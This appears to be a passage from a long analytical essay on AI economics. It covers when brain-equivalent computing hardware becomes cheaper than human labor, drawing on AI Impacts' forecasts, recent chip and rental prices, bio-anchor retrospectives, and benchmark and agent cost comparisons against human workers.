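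Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate. This correctly gives the widest range, since slow progress puts the crossing further from the present in either direction, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the growth rate, R. At the fast rate, with R at 1.78, the same inputs give −3.5 to 10.5 years, or 2014 to 2028, compared with an upper end of 41 years at the slow rate.

The early end of the projected range also looks wrong given historical prices. The easiest target corresponds to about $0.26 per GFLOPS, and in 2008 people were still debating whether GPU prices had fallen to $0.20 per GFLOPS.

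AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions in place of the endpoints. Its own brain estimate gave −14 to 22 years, and a much wider set of estimates gave −31 to 99. These results implied a chance of around 20% to 40% that human-level hardware already existed. AI Impacts gave the narrower estimates 60% of the weight and the wider ones 40%. It settled on a 30% chance that the hardware had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later, but said it was not confident in these numbers.

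The weights make little difference to the 30%. If one set of estimates gave 20% and the other 40%, the weighted average would be 28% or 32%, depending on which was which. The weights matter much more for the 25%, because the narrower range ends around 2040 and most of the probability after that date must come from the wider estimates. Anyone who thinks that matching a brain's abilities takes far less computing than copying its chemistry would give the wider estimates less weight and expect the hardware sooner than AI Impacts did.

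### Prices since 2023

The price of AI computing has recently been falling at closer to its old rate. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives this rate, though its sales data end in December 2025.

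Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The data cover only three years and include one such jump, so they are a limited basis for projecting a trend.

Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which would be the easiest way to make price-performance look better. But buyers do benefit from shorter numbers, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to less precise formats as manufacturers build chips for those formats.

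### A current chip against the threshold

Where a chip falls relative to AI Impacts' threshold of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar depends on the number format used. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. It performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI's data. The last column shows prices for AI Impacts' whole range for the brain, 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, based on three years of continuous running.

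| Chip and number format | FLOPS per dollar | Cost per hour of a brain's worth |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | $10 to $340 |
| H100, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | $5 to $170 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | $6 to $193 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 13 × 10¹⁰ | $3 to $97 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 27 × 10¹⁰ | $1.40 to $48 |

Every row is above the low end of the threshold, and the GB200 reaches the high end at 8 bits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, or 0.26 × 10¹⁰ per dollar, which is below the low end, partly because of what the chip is designed for. A gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched at $1,599 with about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 5.2 × 10¹⁰ per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit performance and warns that AI training, which usually runs at lower precision, may be faster than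 the chart implies.

Strictly, the threshold calls for 64-bit arithmetic, because the conversion from TEPS to FLOPS behind it used supercomputer scores measured at that precision. Those scores don't measure how precise a synapse is, so the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that AI programs use are a more sensible comparison. Carlsmith's range for the brain doesn't depend on the conversion. Its upper end, 10¹⁷ FLOPS, requires 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar, which the H100 just reaches at 16 bits.

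On the more credible brain estimates, the arithmetic already costs less than $100 an hour. Using the average American cost of labor instead roughly doubles the threshold, and the GB200 gets close to the top of that range only at 4 bits. These figures all assume peak speed and leave out the rest of the server, electricity and the extra memory that a single copy might need.

Grace's 2015 projection has held up better than the 2017 correction to it. A tenfold fall every four years would have brought level 4 hardware down to about $215 an hour by the end of 2025, while the slower rates would have left it at $8,500 to $21,000. On a GB200, 10¹⁸ FLOPS cost $570 an hour at 16 bits, $280 at 8 bits and $140 at 4 bits. The projection's success was partly luck, because her starting price was too high and she didn't anticipate the move to numbers with fewer bits.

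If the 8-bit price falls tenfold every 5.8 years, it reaches $100 an hour in 2028 for level 4, in about 2051 for level 5 and in about 2069 for level 6. Only the first date is near enough to project with much confidence from a three-year trend.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Renting the same chips became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. These are different measures, so they don't form one series.

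The cloud provider Nebius also raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to the TMTPost news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Renting an H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, and a newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50.

Rents can rise while price-performance at purchase improves. Price-performance compares what a dollar buys in successive generations of chips, while rent is the price of an hour on a chip that is already running and depends on demand. A better chip normally lowers the rent on older ones, and before late 2025 most of the industry expected Blackwell to lower H100 rents. But Blackwell chips arrived too slowly to meet demand, particularly from AI agents that work through long tasks, and buyers who can't get the better chip for months will pay more for the old one. SemiAnalysis reported that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to come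 online until August or September.

Expensive memory made the shortage worse. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Purchase prices are now rising too. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported that Nvidia told customers to expect increases of more than 15% on systems shipping from early 2027. Morganbesser's *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (2026) attributed the increases to memory costs. After a 15% increase, a dollar buys 13% less performance, so a new chip has to be at least 15% faster than the old one to match its price-performance.

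An H100 bought for $26,000 costs $0.99 an hour over three years. Renting one costs $2.74 an hour, or 2.8 times as much. In 2015, AI Impacts reported a much larger, hundredfold gap between cloud and purchase prices. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, a renter would reach a given hourly cost about two and a half years later than a buyer. For 10¹⁶ FLOPS at 16 bits, renting raises the cost from $10 to $28 an hour.

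## Judging whether the first human-level AI would undercut workers

A low price for brain-equivalent hardware doesn't by itself mean that AI will compete with human workers. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Hardware equal to a brain costs less per hour than a worker.
2. The first human-level software uses hardware about as efficiently as a brain does.
3. The software arrives after the hardware has become cheap.
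4. Hardware is most of the cost of getting useful work out of the system.

If all four hold, the first human-level AI undercuts workers as soon as it exists, and its owner can copy it onto any suitable computer. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes this case, in which there are probably many powerful systems once there is one. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first system costs far more than a worker and stays rare. It would still be human-level, and people might build it for research or prestige, but not to save on salaries.

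AI Impacts' pages give no probabilities for these two cases. In 2017 the group put a 75% chance on human-level hardware existing by 2040, so anyone who expected human-level software in exactly 2040 could read this as a 75% chance of an overhang. But the group published no matching forecast for software, and its surveys can't be used as one because the answers already take running costs into account.

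Current chip prices make an overhang more likely, but it would also require enough chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and could earn $20 or even $200 by doing a knowledge worker's job. Firms would bid against each other for such chips and push up rents until supply caught up, so the first cheap systems might not stay cheap for anyone renting the hardware.

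### How long an expensive system would stay expensive

AI Impacts gave one argument that human-level AI would not cost more than human workers for long. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, so the first human-level AI might not either, and falling hardware prices would soon close a gap of that size. A tenfold gap would take 5.8 years to close at the rate hardware prices have fallen since 2023, and 4 to 16 years at the rates AI Impacts used.

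AI Impacts' caveats weaken the argument a lot. Some applications cost more than ten times as much as a human, and an early system may be slow as well as expensive. If it costs ten times a worker's hourly wage to run for an hour and takes ten hours to do an hour's work, the same output costs 100 times as much, which doubles the wait before it undercuts workers. The group concluded that it was hard to infer anything useful about the length of that wait.

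Existing applications are also a biased sample, because firms keep running a program only if it is worth the money. A program that costs a thousand times a person's wage rarely gets past the demonstration stage, but the first human-level AI could easily be a demonstration.

AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) raises the possibility that extra hardware might make AI competitive with human labor even if hardware prices don't fall. Suppose a system that matches one person costs ten times a wage, and doubling its hardware quadruples its performance. Ten times as much hardware then costs 100 wages but does the work of 100 people, so the large system breaks even although the small one doesn't. If doubling the hardware gives less than double the performance, a bigger system costs more for the same work, and the owner would do better to run more copies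 of the small one.

Which case applies depends on how one measures performance. AI Impacts imagined software that gains 20 IQ points with every doubling of hardware. Being 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that had defeated thousands of scientists, even though 20 points per doubling sounds like a poor return. The group had not investigated how performance scales in practice.

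AI agents now provide some evidence. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analyzed a chart of agents' results on software tasks. At small budgets, the length of task an agent could complete grew faster than spending, but past a certain point it grew more slowly and eventually stalled. Extra computing was therefore worth the money only up to a limit, which differed between models.

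### How many minds the world's computers could run

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, worked out how large an overhang could have been at the time. AI Impacts (2016) had estimated that all the world's computers performed 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS at the end of 2015. The median brain estimate it knew of was 10¹⁸ FLOPS, so at the low end:

2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 200 minds

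The high end gives 1,500. (The caption on Grace's chart appears to swap the labels for high and low world hardware.) She compared the result to the staff of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. She thought that would be remarkable but wouldn't overwhelm everything else going on in the world.

The high estimate of the world's computing hardware is based on spending. People spent at most about $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, which would buy 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS at $3 per GFLOPS. Three years of such purchases would add up to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS. The $3 price was probably at least three times too high, so the same money would have bought more computing. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date.

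The choice of estimate for the brain's computing power matters far more. The median of 10¹⁸ is the same as the misprinted figure for Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 emulation. With the corrected figure of 10¹⁹, the number of minds falls to only 20 to 150. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ gives 200,000 to 1.5 million minds, and Moravec's gives up to 50 million.

More recent estimates start from AI models instead of the brain. 80,000 Hours estimates that if current models could do a mid-level engineer's work, existing data centers could produce the output of millions of engineers. By comparison, probably fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research today. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise expect that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there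 are leading human ones.

### Whether the brain is a guide to software

Most of these calculations assume that human-level software will need about as much computing as a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this starting point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which stages imaginary arguments with Moravec and later forecasters. He says the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first of these. In his view, the brain shows how much computing evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's.

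He compares this with predicting that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about what a brain runs on. Nobody would predict that, because computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky expects they use computation just as differently. He is confident that good enough software could match a person with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do much more efficiently in sequence. Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence.

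Five years earlier, Grace had replied that brains produce intelligent behavior from some amount of computing, so they lie somewhere in the range of possible efficiencies, and one data point in that range is better than none. She added that some routes to AI, most obviously brain emulation, might end up roughly as efficient as a brain.

The electricity comparison is also a little unfair. Carlsmith's estimate from image-recognition programs roughly matched the one from counting signals, which is some evidence of how much computing software needs to do what a brain does, at least for vision. But these estimates can't be used to predict a date, because better software needs less computing for the same ability. AI Impacts' projections assume that software efficiency stays fixed.

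Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" tried to correct for this. She estimated the computing needed to train human-level AI, based partly on the brain, and allowed for improvements in both hardware and software. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that growth in computing largely matched her forecast and that progress stayed smooth enough to measure. Her error was in assuming that training algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Replacing her inputs and those of a related 2023 model with measured ones moves the 2023 model's forecast from 2043 to about 2030.

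Yudkowsky was therefore right that hardware trends alone would give the wrong date. The retrospective gives less support to his expectation that a new approach to AI would make such calculations irrelevant, since none has appeared. It is harder to say whether the brain was a good anchor until someone builds human-level AI.

### Training many copies and paying for long reasoning

AI Impacts estimated the cost of running a finished system. Today's systems also need training, which takes far more computing than answering one question. This makes it less likely that the first human-level system will be rare and expensive to run.

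Suppose a developer trains a system for 100 days using 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times what GPT-3 took in 2020. That requires hardware capable of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS (10²⁶ operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds). After training, the same hardware could run about 11,600 copies of a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, if it has enough memory. So a developer who can afford to train such a system already has the hardware for a large workforce. A single expensive machine is more plausible if the AI is a scanned brain, because copying an existing mind might take little training.

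The training cost per hour of work also becomes small when it is spread over many copies. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $38,000 to each hour of work when one copy runs for three years, but $3.30 when 11,600 copies do.

Long reasoning, however, raises costs. Many recent models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when they write more. The cost of a task then depends on how much someone is willing to spend on it, and the first system to reach a new level of performance is often very expensive to run.

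### Puzzles that models and people both solved

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consist of visual puzzles that people can solve without special training. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 became the first model to pass the nominal human baseline on the original set. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) estimates that it scored 76% at $200 a task and 88% at $20,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the higher score took 172 times as much computing as the lower one. The dollar figures are rough, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* (2025), an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the higher score at about $4,500 a task.

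The best figure for human costs comes from ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set. Johnivan (2025) reported in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* that more than 400 people took the test and that the panel averaged 60% at $17 a task. ARC Prize (2025) included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and models also get two attempts.

Against a human cost of $17, o3 cost about 12 times as much in its cheaper setting and 265 to 1,200 times as much in its expensive one. AI Impacts' tenfold rule is close for the cheaper setting but far off for the expensive one.

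But the gap closed quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original puzzles for about $12 a task, nearly 400 times less than the $4,500 of a year earlier. Better chips alone, improving at the rate since 2023, would have taken about 14 years to bring the cost down from $4,500 to $17. On ARC-AGI-2, another version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Human participants earned $5 a puzzle on top of a fee of $115 to $150 for turning up, so the model cost less than the $5 alone.

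These comparisons count no human checking, and the test needs none because the organizers already know the answers. An employer usually doesn't.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

ARC-AGI is an extreme case. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the trend more broadly, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The researchers multiplied the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for that model, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. On tests of science knowledge and mathematics, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. For software engineering, they had only 21 data points, too few to establish that the cost fell.

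At that pace, the cost of a system that starts at ten times a worker's wage would fall to that wage in 12 to 17 months. Gundlach and colleagues attributed roughly a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. They used openly available models to limit the effect of competition on prices, then divided out the effect of cheaper hardware.

The cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the same period, because new models are larger and reason for longer. A firm that always buys the newest model may not save money, even as last year's performance becomes much cheaper. The study includes no human labor costs, so it measures how fast the gap between AI and human costs is closing but not how large that gap is.

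### Agents and professional work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares models with workers. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, supplied tasks based on their own work, and experts compared the results without knowing which came from a model. OpenAI reported that leading models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the professionals. These figures cover only the model's running time and the price of using it, not the human work of supervising it, correcting it and fitting its output into a business. If a professional needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check the model's version, using the model can be at most seven times cheaper.

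Ord's figures for agents include much higher costs. Using a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, he took tasks at which each agent succeeds half the time and divided the cost of an attempt by the time a human would need. Human software engineers cost $120 an hour on the same chart.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (best value) | $13 (where progress stalls) |
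| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (best value) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks. The OpenAI figures are probably too high, as he warned, because METR estimated them from an older model's prices. His method may also overstate costs generally, because it divides a spending limit by the length of a task, and an agent may not use the whole limit.

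He counted only the cost of running the model, but checking its work can cost more. For example, suppose a 45-minute task costs an engineer's employer $90, and GPT-5 attempts it for about $10 and succeeds half the time. If an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each result, at $30, and redoes the failures, at an average of $45 per task, the total is about $85. The employer saves only about 6%, even though the agent's price is a ninth of the engineer's. Making the agent reliable would save another $45, compared with $10 for making it free.

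METR's software tasks also make the agents look better than they would in real jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and that the human times are closer to a new hire's or contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project well.

METR (2026) then measured the budget at which people become better value than agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR calculated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved. It let six models work on their own, starting from a highly optimized record, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments.

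The break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest and finished with a speedup of about 1.5%, which would cost $3,750 in human labor. GPT-5.5 broke even at $2,300 and reached a speedup of about 1%. Both were cheaper than people for the first few improvements and more expensive after that. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, partly because METR's setup wasted computing power.

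The results depend heavily on the price of human labor. Opus 4.8 breaks even at $120 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000 in labor, and at $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The human cost estimate leaves out GPU time, which the contributors said was modest, and the agents' estimate leaves out human review. That review mattered because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the test.

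The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested the newer Opus 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance, which should raise the break-even budget.
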